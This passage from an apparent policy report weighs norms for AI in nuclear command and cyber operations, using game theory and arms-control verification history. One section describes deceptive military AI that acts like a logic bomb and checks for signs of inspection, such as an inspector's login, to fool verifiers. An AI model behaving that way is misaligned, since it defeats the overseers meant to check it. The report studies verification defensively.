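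Specific reciprocity is awkward for nuclear command systems. If Russia broke into an American warning system, the equivalent reply would be to break into a Russian one, which would add to the danger the norm is meant to reduce. But a penalty doesn't have to resemble the offence. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that it must hurt the offender at least as much as the breach helped it, whether or not it matches the harm to the victim. Imposing sanctions or ending cooperation elsewhere could be enough.

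### Rules that both sides can recognise

Rivals who barely talk to each other can still settle on a limit if one possible limit stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) calls such an option a focal point, meaning a choice that each side expects the other to expect. In one of his informal tests of the idea, two players had to divide $100 without communicating and got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50.

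In another experiment, closer to war, players acted as two commanders who had to choose, without talking, where on a map to stop their troops. Any overlap or gap between their lines meant a fight. Well over half the players chose the river. Among those who chose some other line, only one of the 56 possible pairings matched. The river was the only line that each side could expect the other to pick, though it was not necessarily fair to both.

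Schelling concludes that a tacit limit must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A government that used a little gas could not have shown that it would stop there.

By this standard, the best rule is to stay out of nuclear command systems altogether. A rule against "serious" interference would leave each side guessing how much the other would tolerate. But a government can stay out only if it can tell which systems are included, which is difficult when one satellite serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A shared list of core systems would define what is off limits.

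The human-control norm has a clear line at the launch decision, because a system either waits for a person or does not, but the line is much less clear for the analysis that informs the decision. A ban on AI in cyber operations would also be simple, but nobody expects the major powers to accept it, and their ordinary security software would violate it. A norm against AI agents entering computers without permission is a better candidate, at least for companies.

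*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling's work on bargaining, argues that this style of thinking substitutes technical fixes and military power for political insight. The criticism applies to some extent here, because a boundary that seems obvious to American officers may not seem obvious to Chinese officers, whose system is built differently. Schelling allows for this, since he says that what stands out depends on who the people are. Rivals may therefore have to talk to find a limit that both recognise, even if they do not have to trust each other.

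### A repeated game

A simple game shows how much detection a norm needs. Suppose two states each decide every year whether to show restraint or cheat by secretly entering the other's command network. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. They both cheat and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Keohane explains that repetition can change this result, because a state that cheats may lose more from the other's later response than it gains by cheating. That works only if the state cares enough about the future.

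Suppose that each state values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year. This could reflect impatience, or a 10% yearly chance that the relationship will end. If both restrain for ever, each gets a total worth

3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + ... = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30.

Suppose also that a detected breach ends restraint for good. From then on each state gets 1 a year, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Detection therefore costs the cheat 20 from next year onwards, or 18 at today's value. Cheating for one year gains 5 − 3 = 2. If *q* is the chance of detection in a year when a state cheats, restraint is the better choice when

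18*q* ≥ 2, which means *q* ≥ 1/9, or about 0.11.

A state that plans to cheat every year faces the same comparison each time, so the threshold does not change.

False accusations make restraint harder to sustain. Let *f* be the chance that restraint collapses in a year when neither state has cheated, and let *q* now be the chance that it collapses in a year when one has. The value of honest restraint, *V*, is this year's 3 plus the discounted value of what follows:

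*V* = 3 + 0.9[(1 − *f*)*V* + 10*f*].

Solving for *V* and subtracting the 10 that remains after a collapse gives the amount a state stands to lose:

*V* − 10 = 2 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

Cheating raises the chance of losing it from *f* to *q*. The state restrains itself if the expected loss is at least as large as the immediate gain of 2:

0.9(*q* − *f*)(*V* − 10) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *q* ≥ 1/9 + 2*f*, or about 0.11 + 2*f*.

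False accusations count twice because they weaken deterrence in two ways. They punish honest states, so only the extra risk of punishment from cheating deters anyone. They also make the agreement less likely to last, so each state has less to lose by breaking it. If *f* is 5%, *q* has to be at least 21%.

### What the numbers imply for hidden intrusions

An intruder who faced the threshold detection risk of 11% a year would still have about a 55% chance of staying hidden for five years, since (8/9)⁵ ≈ 0.55. Long-hidden intrusions such as Volt Typhoon's are therefore not enough to show that detection is too rare for a norm to work. They also cannot show that it is frequent enough, because nobody can count the intrusions that remain hidden.

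In the game, a detected breach also leads straight to a penalty. A real victim has to notice the intruder, identify the state behind it and decide to act. If the victim has a 40% chance of noticing in a given year, a 50% chance of then naming the right state, and a 75% chance of then acting, *q* is only

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.15.

That is above 11%, but restraint would fail if false accusations ended the agreement more often than about once in 50 years. A third country could cause such an accusation by breaking in and leaving traces that pointed to the rival.

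A victim can catch more cheats by demanding less proof before it acts, but it will then accuse more innocent states too. Under the formula, a lower standard of proof helps only if *q* rises more than twice as much as *f*. Two governments that assume the worst about every intrusion could therefore destroy a norm that both were following.

A temporary penalty would make mistakes less harmful but would require better detection. If a detected breach suspended restraint for five years, the cheat would lose 2 in each of those years, a total worth about 7.4 today. If there were no false accusations, the required chance of detection would rise to 2 / 7.4, or about 27%.

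The payoffs are invented, so 11% is not an estimate for any real pair of states. The game also assumes that governments weigh consequences consistently. In *International Relations Theory*, Kydd makes a similar rationality assumption and calls it "clearly false" as a description of states, though perhaps close enough in some contexts. The game is more useful for showing that a norm becomes easier to sustain as detection improves, and harder as false accusations or the gains from cheating increase.

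### When each side would rather hold back

Some rivals do not want to cheat if the other side restrains itself. Suppose cheating alone has a payoff of only 2 in the table instead of 5, perhaps because it makes an accidental war more likely. Each state now prefers to restrain itself if the other does (3 rather than 2), but still prefers to cheat if the other cheats (1 rather than 0). In this situation, called an assurance game, mutual restraint and mutual cheating are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

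Let *p* be the chance, in one state's view, that the other will restrain. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if

3*p* ≥ 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 1/2.

If being the only side to show restraint would be disastrous, with a payoff of −8 instead of 0, *p* must be at least 90%. A government that fears losing its whole deterrent therefore needs a lot of reassurance, even if neither side wants to attack.

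Trust matters much more in this game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), also by Andrew Kydd, explains how mistrust can spiral even when nobody misreads the evidence. Two states that both want restraint may each take precautions because neither can rule out that the other wants to exploit it. Each then treats the other's precautions as a reason to take more. But Kydd concludes that most spirals don't involve two states that both want restraint, so suspicion is often justified.

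One remedy is a costly signal, a step that a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to take. For example, a government could move its nuclear communications to separate satellites, which would be expensive and make little sense if it expected attacks on nuclear satellites to continue. A promise alone is a weaker signal, because a cheat can make it too. But a promise still helps if breaking it would embarrass the government or force it to overrule its own officers.

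The human-control norm is closest to an assurance game. Most leaders would rather not let a machine start a nuclear war, and they have more reason to keep people in charge if their rivals do the same. A leader who fears a very fast attack may automate anyway, and one who wants more believable threats may do so whatever his rivals choose. If no leader had either motive, the situation would be what Keohane calls harmony, in which each state's preferred policy already suits the others and they don't need to cooperate.

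The incentives behind the non-interference norm depend on which two countries are involved. For the United States and Russia, the ability to sabotage each other's command systems may do more harm, by raising the risk of war, than the damage it would prevent. If both governments believe this, sabotage is an assurance problem, in which each prefers to refrain if the other does. Spying on the same systems is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants the intelligence whether or not the other collects it. With North Korea, the American government might prefer that both sides be free to interfere rather than that both refrain. The norm would then not benefit both countries, and better detection of violations could not make it work.

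A norm against AI cyber weapons mostly resembles a prisoner's dilemma. A state would like its rival to stop building attack tools, but would gain by continuing to build its own. Preventing companies' AI agents from accidentally breaking into foreign networks is closer to an assurance problem, because a government gets blamed for such accidents without any planned benefit, and the main difficulty is convincing a rival that an intrusion was an accident.

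### How norms spread

The games take the states' preferences as fixed. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how norms can change those preferences in three stages. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a norm. If enough do, others follow quickly, partly to look respectable and partly to fit in. Eventually people obey the norm without debating it.

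Finnemore and Sikkink's example of votes for women shows how sudden the change can be. The campaign took over 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade 20 countries. Another 48 or so adopted women's suffrage in the next 20 years, some of them without any domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm rarely reaches this turning point before about a third of the world's states accept it. They add that certain states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

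Resolution 80/23 on human control meets one of these two conditions but not the other. The 118 states that voted for it are about 61% of the UN's members, far more than a third. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, and only they can keep a person in charge of a nuclear launch. More support from states without nuclear weapons would increase the pressure on the nine but could not substitute for their support.

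The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the norms against landmines and cluster munitions gained support partly because great powers opposed them, which gives campaigners some reason for hope. But those norms could be useful without the great powers because many smaller states owned the weapons and could give them up. A norm on AI cyber operations resembles those cases more than a nuclear norm does, because many countries have hackers and can host AI companies.

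Governments can also support a norm without complying with it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how governments justify themselves. For example, the United States explained why it felt it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if nobody had objected. By that test, the norm of human control already has some force, since Britain, France and the United States repeated their own promise when they voted against the resolution. The test doesn't show that they would keep the promise if doing so put them at a disadvantage.

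### Promises that states would keep anyway

A good record of compliance may only mean that states made easy promises. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district rehearse 75% less than those in a neighbouring district but make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise tend to avoid agreements that they expect to break.

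Downs and colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would have. In their model of a trade agreement, two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. They note that governments strengthened the World Trade Organization's power to authorise retaliation as trade rules became more demanding. They find little depth in most Cold War arms control.

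The same relation holds in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the payoff for being the only one to cheat were 3.2 instead of 5, the gain from a breach would be only 0.2, and the required chance of detection would fall from 11% to about 1.1%. A record of compliance with such an agreement would be poor evidence that equally weak detection was enough for one where cheating brings a larger gain.

This objection is largely right about human control, because the governments that promised it had little wish to automate a launch. But an easy promise can still be useful in an assurance game. Even if a government would keep people in charge anyway, its rival doesn't know that and can learn it from a believable promise. A promise can also become harder to keep. A government might accept human control when its command system seems safe, then face pressure to automate ten years later, after a rival develops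 faster missiles.

The reply is weaker for non-interference and for a ban on AI attack tools. Those norms would require some governments to give up things they value, so a promise without penalties is not enough.

### A single large gain in war

The threat of future losses works best when states expect to deal with each other for a long time and each breach gains little. Both conditions may fail in a nuclear crisis. Even if detection were certain, losing later restraint would lower the cheat's total payoff in the game by only 18. A state would break the norm if the payoff from cheating once exceeded 21, or seven times the yearly payoff from mutual restraint. The payoff from an attack that seemed likely to save a capital city would easily exceed that.

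Expecting the relationship to end soon has the same effect. If leaders thought there was an even chance of it ending before the next round, each round would count for half as much as the one before. Restraint would then hold only if detection were certain. If they thought the relationship was more likely than not to end, restraint would fail even with certain detection.

A norm might still stop states from preparing such an attack in peacetime, when an intruder usually needs months to gain access. But governments would also consider what they could gain from that access in a war. Suppose hidden access would be worth 500 in a war and the chance of war is 1% a year. The expected yearly gain from cheating then rises by 5, from 2 to 7, and the required chance of detection rises from 11% to 7/18, or about 39%.

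Peacetime restraint is therefore possible, but it requires much better detection than the basic game implies. Once a major war has begun, governments are more likely to spare a command system because they fear an immediate nuclear launch than because they fear losing a useful norm. They can still use the norm to identify which systems are dangerous to hit.

### Vague wording

Diplomats often use vague language so that everyone can sign, which may remove the focal point. Another of Schelling's experiments illustrates the risk. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax without communicating. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size, spending habits and other matters, the proportional split was no longer obvious, and most people fell back on an equal split.

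Exceptions and undefined terms can also weaken a norm. If a pledge protects command systems "as appropriate", a government cannot predict which intrusions its rival will regard as breaches. Vague wording lowers *q* because a guilty state can argue that it did nothing wrong. It also raises *f* because an innocent state can be blamed for something it thought was allowed.

Schelling notes that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can confuse matters by finding several definitions for every term. A government that asks for definitions may therefore be trying either to make a norm work or to prevent it from working. Other governments can test which by asking it to propose its own wording.

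Vagueness is less harmful if some cases remain clear. A government that feeds false missile tracks into a rival's warning system has interfered with it under any reasonable definition, even if the parties disagree about whether copying files counts as interference. A vague norm could restrain the worst acts and leave the disputed ones to later talks. But governments that want to keep their options open have little reason to hold those talks, so the norm may only ever cover the clear cases.

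### Rules, training and reputation inside a state

A norm can work inside a government even when rival governments cannot enforce it. Keohane shows how an organisation can change a prisoner's dilemma by changing what its members stand to lose. Two prisoners who belong to the Mafia would probably not confess, because the Mafia would kill anyone who did. Similarly, a colonel who could lose his career for entering a foreign command network without approval would have a strong reason to stay out, even if his country might gain from the intrusion.

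Domestic rules can also make restraint routine. A cyber unit could check each target against a list of forbidden systems before starting an operation. This would reduce breaches of the norm that no leader intended and give rivals fewer reasons to suspect a deliberate one.

Training can make such rules last longer. Finnemore and Sikkink explain that professional education teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job, so governments staffed by professionals tend to reflect those values. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, helped states teach the first Geneva Convention to their soldiers. A nuclear officer who has practised questioning a computer's warning is more likely to do so when there are only minutes to decide. But training cannot stop a leader who deliberately orders an attack and finds officers willing to carry it out.

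A norm can also leave one side at a disadvantage. Keohane describes a game in which one player has strong scruples about cheating and the other has none, so the first holds back and the second exploits it. A country that trained its officers to leave foreign command systems alone could end up in the first player's position. This risk matters much less for a norm of human control over nuclear launches, because keeping people in the decision protects a country from its own mistakes whatever its rivals do.

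Reputation gives governments another reason to comply. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that leaders want other states to see them as legitimate, partly because foreign criticism can weaken their support at home. They expect governments that are insecure about their international standing to be the most eager to adopt new norms. A rising power that wants to be seen as responsible could therefore find a norm attractive, but concern for reputation has little influence on a government that benefits from seeming dangerous.

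Officials who already favour restraint can also cite an international norm when arguing with colleagues. An officer who opposes an operation against a foreign warning system has a stronger case if his government has publicly called such operations unacceptable, because he can warn of embarrassment abroad as well as nuclear war. But the government will be embarrassed only if somebody discovers the operation and is willing to expose it, and a victim may stay silent to avoid revealing how it detected the intrusion.

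## How compliance could be checked

A government needs evidence to punish or embarrass a rival for breaking a norm, and verification means collecting and assessing that evidence. Evidence is becoming scarcer even for missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that no binding rules now make those forces transparent. The three proposed norms mostly concern software, which is much harder to check than missiles.

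### Missiles and software

Missiles are large and take a long time to build, and inspectors can measure them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by neutron radiation, as Fujimoto and Benz recount.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Lin argues that satellites cannot detect AI work and that visits would add little. Inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without reading the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise what the code is for. Even with honest access to a system that learned from data, inspectors might not be able to tell whether it complied,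 because its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that people cannot readily interpret.

Software is also quick to change. An inspection exposes a violation only if the host cannot hide it before the inspectors arrive. With a day's notice, a government could not dismantle a missile factory, but it could replace a program in minutes and restore the old one after the inspectors left.

Inspecting software can also harm the inspected state, because a rival that reads the code of a warning computer may find a way to break into it. Counting missile silos, by contrast, reveals little that satellites do not already show.

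### Enough openness, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the tension between transparency and security. An agreement has to be transparent enough for each side to detect cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting state doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. If inspections thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

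Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt to build a weapon succeeds in a given period, *k* the cost of the attempt, and *G* the gain from success. Let *S* be the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, and *τ* the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

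[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is what a cheating state expects to lose, since it forfeits *S* if it is caught or if its new weapon becomes known. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If *λ* is 20%, *τ* must be at least 38%. If the weapon is quicker to build and *λ* is 30%, *τ* must be at least 71%. If the most thorough inspections the host can safely allow would catch half of all attempts, the two states could agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

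Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown how to reach him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Saddam. That is too confident, since some American officials had other reasons for wanting him gone.

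The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. It later proposed a sensor at a single missile factory, which would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the designs of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the arrangement good enough.

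Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that a compliant state never looks guilty. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but intruders in computer networks can forge evidence, so the rate might not be modest. Their theory is therefore probably too optimistic about cyber agreements.

### The trade-off in each norm

A government could prove that its hackers were staying out of a rival's command network only by revealing their targets and tools, which would ruin their other operations. But the rival can search its own network for intruders, so the non-interference norm can work without inspections. The rival faces a similar trade-off if it wants to prove a breach to others, because the evidence may show the intruder how to avoid detection next time. A list of core systems that are off limits also carries a risk, because attackers could use it to choose targets.

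The human-control norm has the most severe trade-off between verification and security. A government that secretly automated its launch decisions would leave no trace in anyone else's network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's weapons. Inspectors would have to follow an order from the leader to the launch crews, so a thorough check would show a rival which links to cut to attack the command system.

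How hard it is to check compliance with a norm on AI cyber weapons depends on what the norm forbids. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and do not look like civilian products. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, likewise find that states need more intrusive inspections when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. This is a reason against banning the development of AI models for cyberattacks. But inspectors would see fewer military secrets at an AI company than at a military base, so governments might accept tests of commercial models while refusing access to their own. Checking a norm against damaging hospitals or power grids would require even less access, because the victim can see the damage.

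### From published doctrine to inspection

The possible checks below run roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Check | What it could prove | What it could not prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What policy a government will defend in public | That its forces follow the policy | Almost nothing secret |
| Report on safeguards | That officials have written specific rules | That the rules are complete or that crews obey them | Some procedures, and perhaps gaps in them |
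| Incident notification | That the sender admits a particular event | That it was an accident, or that there were no others | What the sender can detect, and how fast |
| Exchange between technical experts | That both sides understand a risk or a term in the same way | What either side has installed | Expertise, and which problems worry each side |
| Demonstration of physical barriers | That the equipment on show blocks a signal or needs two people | That all launch sites use it, or that no other route exists | Part of the launch system's design |
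| Inspection | What equipment is at the site that day | What is at undeclared sites, or what changes later | The site's layout, equipment and possible weaknesses |

Published doctrine is useful only if its terms are clear, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that the main terms are still unclear. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Britain promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. It could keep that promise even if software handled every step after the prime minister's decision.

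Doctrine can also depend on labels that outsiders cannot check. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command in which some players suggested telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. The adversary would have had no way to tell whether this was true, especially as players were also willing to keep such systems switched on during a crisis.

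A report on safeguards could be more specific. A government might state how many people must act to send a launch order, whether any AI system has a data connection to the launch network, and how often crews practise rejecting false alarms. The IAEA checks states' nuclear declarations for both correctness and completeness, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains. Without inspectors, a rival could not confirm that a report was correct or complete. But detailed reports make lying riskier, because a leak or a defector could later contradict a specific claim.

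The United States and Russia have tried incident notification. In 2013 they agreed to use their existing nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia kept denying that it had interfered, so the facts remained in dispute. The US-China incident channel would have the same limit. A government's silence on such a channel also proves little unless that government regularly reports small and embarrassing incidents.

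Technical participants in the study by Wehsener and colleagues thought that governments could agree on common tests for AI systems while keeping sensitive methods secret. American and Chinese engineers could, for example, agree on how to test whether a warning system detects corrupted data, then each run the test on their own systems without revealing the designs. Each side could learn something useful about its own system even if it didn't trust the other's results.

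Physical barriers are easier to demonstrate. A one-way data link is usually an optical cable with a light source at only one end and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving end cannot send anything back. Equipment can also enforce the two-person rule. In American missile launch centres, the launch switches are too far apart for one person to turn both at once. A government could show a rival's engineers a spare console or link, away from any working launch site.

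This would give the host more control over what visitors learned. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats such control as one of three factors that decide whether a technology helps arms control. The others are how well states can monitor one another without cooperation and how much the technology helps them hide things. A spare console would not stop a government from hiding a different console elsewhere.

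Even a legal right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member has done so. A government that demands an inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may prompt the other state to demand one in return.

Combining weak checks can improve the chance of detecting a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, but still treats imperfect measures as useful in combination. If five independent checks each had a 10% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any deception that defeated one check also defeated the other four, the chance would remain 10%.

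### Finding out who attacked

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyber attack. Investigators start with traces of the intrusion, such as malicious code, the addresses of servers the code contacted, and the hours when the intruder typed commands. They compare these with earlier operations and try to find out who rented the servers. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted the attackers' messages or broken into their computers. Governments are least willing to publish this evidence, which is often the strongest.

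The attack on the film company Sony Pictures in November 2014 shows how difficult it can be to prove publicly who carried out a cyberattack. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month, citing similar code and shared internet addresses. Some independent experts found this evidence unconvincing. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years, which the FBI had not mentioned.

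Governments sometimes publish detailed evidence with their accusations. In July 2018 the United States charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking the Democratic Party and others during the 2016 election campaign. The indictment named the officers and their units and described some of their internet searches. It was far more persuasive than a bare accusation, but it came two years after the hacking and gave Russia clues about how investigators had tracked its officers.

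Publishing evidence can also make it less useful in future. Suppose that investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that a particular state is responsible, and then find a tool which that state uses in 60% of its operations. If other attackers would leave the same tool behind 10% of the time, the chance that the state is responsible rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

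If publicity made the tool easy to imitate and others used it 30% of the time, the same discovery would raise the chance to only 67%.

Delay weakens punishment because the attacker keeps what it gained while the victim looks for proof. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for the NotPetya virus of June 2017. The European Union, whose members must agree unanimously on sanctions, took three years to impose any. After such a delay, a government may want the attacker's help with something else. Allies can also use doubt about who was responsible as a respectable excuse to do nothing.

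An attack on a nuclear command system during a crisis would make these problems much worse. The victim might have only hours to decide whether to respond, and a response against the wrong country could start a war. Attribution is therefore more useful for punishing peacetime intrusions than for managing a crisis. It cannot help check compliance with the human-control norm, because a government that automates its own launch system has not attacked anyone.

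### Can an AI model send a launch order?

Suppose a government announces that no AI model can send an order to launch nuclear weapons. Lin points out that in every known system a leader's order passes down a human chain of command, so the claim is plausible. A sceptical rival would need evidence on at least six points:

1. What counts as an AI model, and what counts as sending. A model that drafts an order for an officer to forward unread has arguably sent it.
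2. Every route by which a valid order can reach a crew, including the backup routes.
3. Which people and machines can feed a message into the transmitter on each route.
4. What code the transmitters run, and whether it is the code that the inspectors read.
5. Where the government keeps the codes that make an order valid, and whether any computer running a model can read them.
6. What changes in an emergency, for example if the capital stops responding.

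Complete evidence of compliance would show a rival how to block or forge a government's launch orders. No nuclear-armed state is likely to share that, so the rival would have to accept partial evidence.

The claim could also be true during a visit and false a week later. Suppose inspectors find on a Monday that a warning model is on one network and the transmitters are on another. Officers read the model's estimate on a screen and type any order by hand. The following Monday, a contractor installs an update that connects the two networks to save the officers some typing, and stores the launch codes where the model can read them. The room looks the same, and the country's leaders may not know that their claim has become false.

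The claim could also be false from the start. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares deceptive military AI to a logic bomb, code that does nothing unusual until it is triggered. Software could block the model's access to the transmitter until communications from the capital stopped. Inspectors could simulate that event, and a realistic simulation can fool a machine. Lin recounts that in November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into an American warning computer caused a false alarm. But a programmer trying to deceive inspectors could make the software check for signs of a test, such as an inspector's login.

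Hardware could secure some of this. With a one-way link, the model could receive reports from the order network but send nothing back over it. Tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened the transmitter, and two switches would require two people. Inspectors could also keep a digital fingerprint of the transmitter's code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it at the next visit without holding the code. They would still need a way to check that the fingerprint the transmitter reported matched the code it was running.

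Players in the Wehsener exercise suggested a more ambitious method, a zero-knowledge review, in which the government would prove mathematically that a program had a certain property without revealing the program. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but inspectors would still have to establish that the transmitter was running that program. The property must also be expressible in mathematics, which might be possible for "accepts orders only from this keyboard" but would not be for "leaves the decision to a person".

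Each side would also worry about checking equipment built by the other. The rival would fear a back door, and the host would fear a hidden microphone. One solution is for the host to supply ten identical devices and let the inspectors choose some to take apart and others to install.

A device at a declared transmitter cannot show that no undeclared transmitter exists. If a government had 12 routes for launch orders and had automated one, inspectors who examined 10 at random would have a 17% chance of missing it. If the government left that route off the list given to inspectors, they would always miss it. Isolating computers from outside networks can also fail. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, which reached Iranian centrifuges even though the plant's computers had no internet connection.

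The claim also covers only the last step. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* urges leaders to examine AI in conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems too, because these shape what leaders believe.

A government could better support the narrower claim that a certain type of launch console has no data connection and needs two people to operate it. Replacing hundreds of consoles would take months and involve many workers, so a rival would be more likely to notice that than a technician changing some code. The claim would still not prove that people controlled the whole system.

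### Lessons from nuclear verification

Not everyone shares Lin's pessimism about software. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the checks used for nuclear test bans, limits on American and Russian weapons, and treaties to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems sometimes failed. In the most serious case, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. Governments then strengthened the checks.

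That record is encouraging but thin. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest systems. If a system faced three attempts and caught all three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because a system with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time. The record also omits any violation that nobody discovered.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, states could manage the foreseeable problems of checking AI rules. His argument covers only the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. It also assumes engineers can develop affordable checks on those chips that protect the users' secrets and the chips' security. If they can, states could verify a rule to stop training a model once its cyber abilities passed a certain level. They could not use the same method to find a small model in a command post,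 or a copy of a large one that a government had already trained. The method is therefore more promising for limits on developing AI cyber weapons than for human control of nuclear launches.

His most useful advice is to start with a limited verification system that states can expand when they have the political will, because each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Notifications and expert exchanges could be a start, though neither would give inspectors a right of access that later negotiators could extend.

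### Showing restraint when power may shift

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries in advance that it would not threaten their survival if it gained a large enough lead in AI to do so. It could make a breach damaging to itself, for instance by staking its reputation on a public promise. It could also offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the feared action very difficult or impossible.

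Patell and Guest see two obstacles to the first method. A penalty that seems large today may not matter to a government that has since become far more powerful, and the government's intentions may change when new leaders take office. They think restraint would be hard to prove if rivals are certain that the United States will gain such power. Proving it becomes easier if rivals are unsure, because modest reassurance may then be enough to keep them from attacking first. The reassurance may also need to last only until the rivals catch up.

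A promise to leave nuclear command systems alone faces the same obstacles. A nuclear crisis can make the loss of reputation seem trivial, and a new president could inherit hidden access to a rival's network from a predecessor who never meant to use it. Removing that access would be more reassuring than a promise, but the government could not prove it had removed all of it without revealing how it got in.

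## Arms control pledges that preceded or accompanied treaties

Nuclear-armed governments have often made promises that their rivals could barely check. Supporters of new norms tend to cite the ones that ended in treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit more than three years before they signed a treaty requiring it. Other promises were treaty clauses, such as the one that protected spy satellites until February 2026. Some have taken the place of treaties that governments never completed, as promises about short-range nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and anti-satellite missile tests still do.

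### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites. American officials also feared that the Soviet Union might station bombs in orbit. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to agree to keep nuclear weapons out of space, and President Kennedy welcomed the offer.

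A month later, the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) welcomed both governments' statements and called on all states "to refrain from placing in orbit" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The vote was unanimous, according to the treaty preamble reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

The United States accepted the resolution without inspections because its officials thought their tracking stations could detect objects in orbit. It also gave up little, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo.

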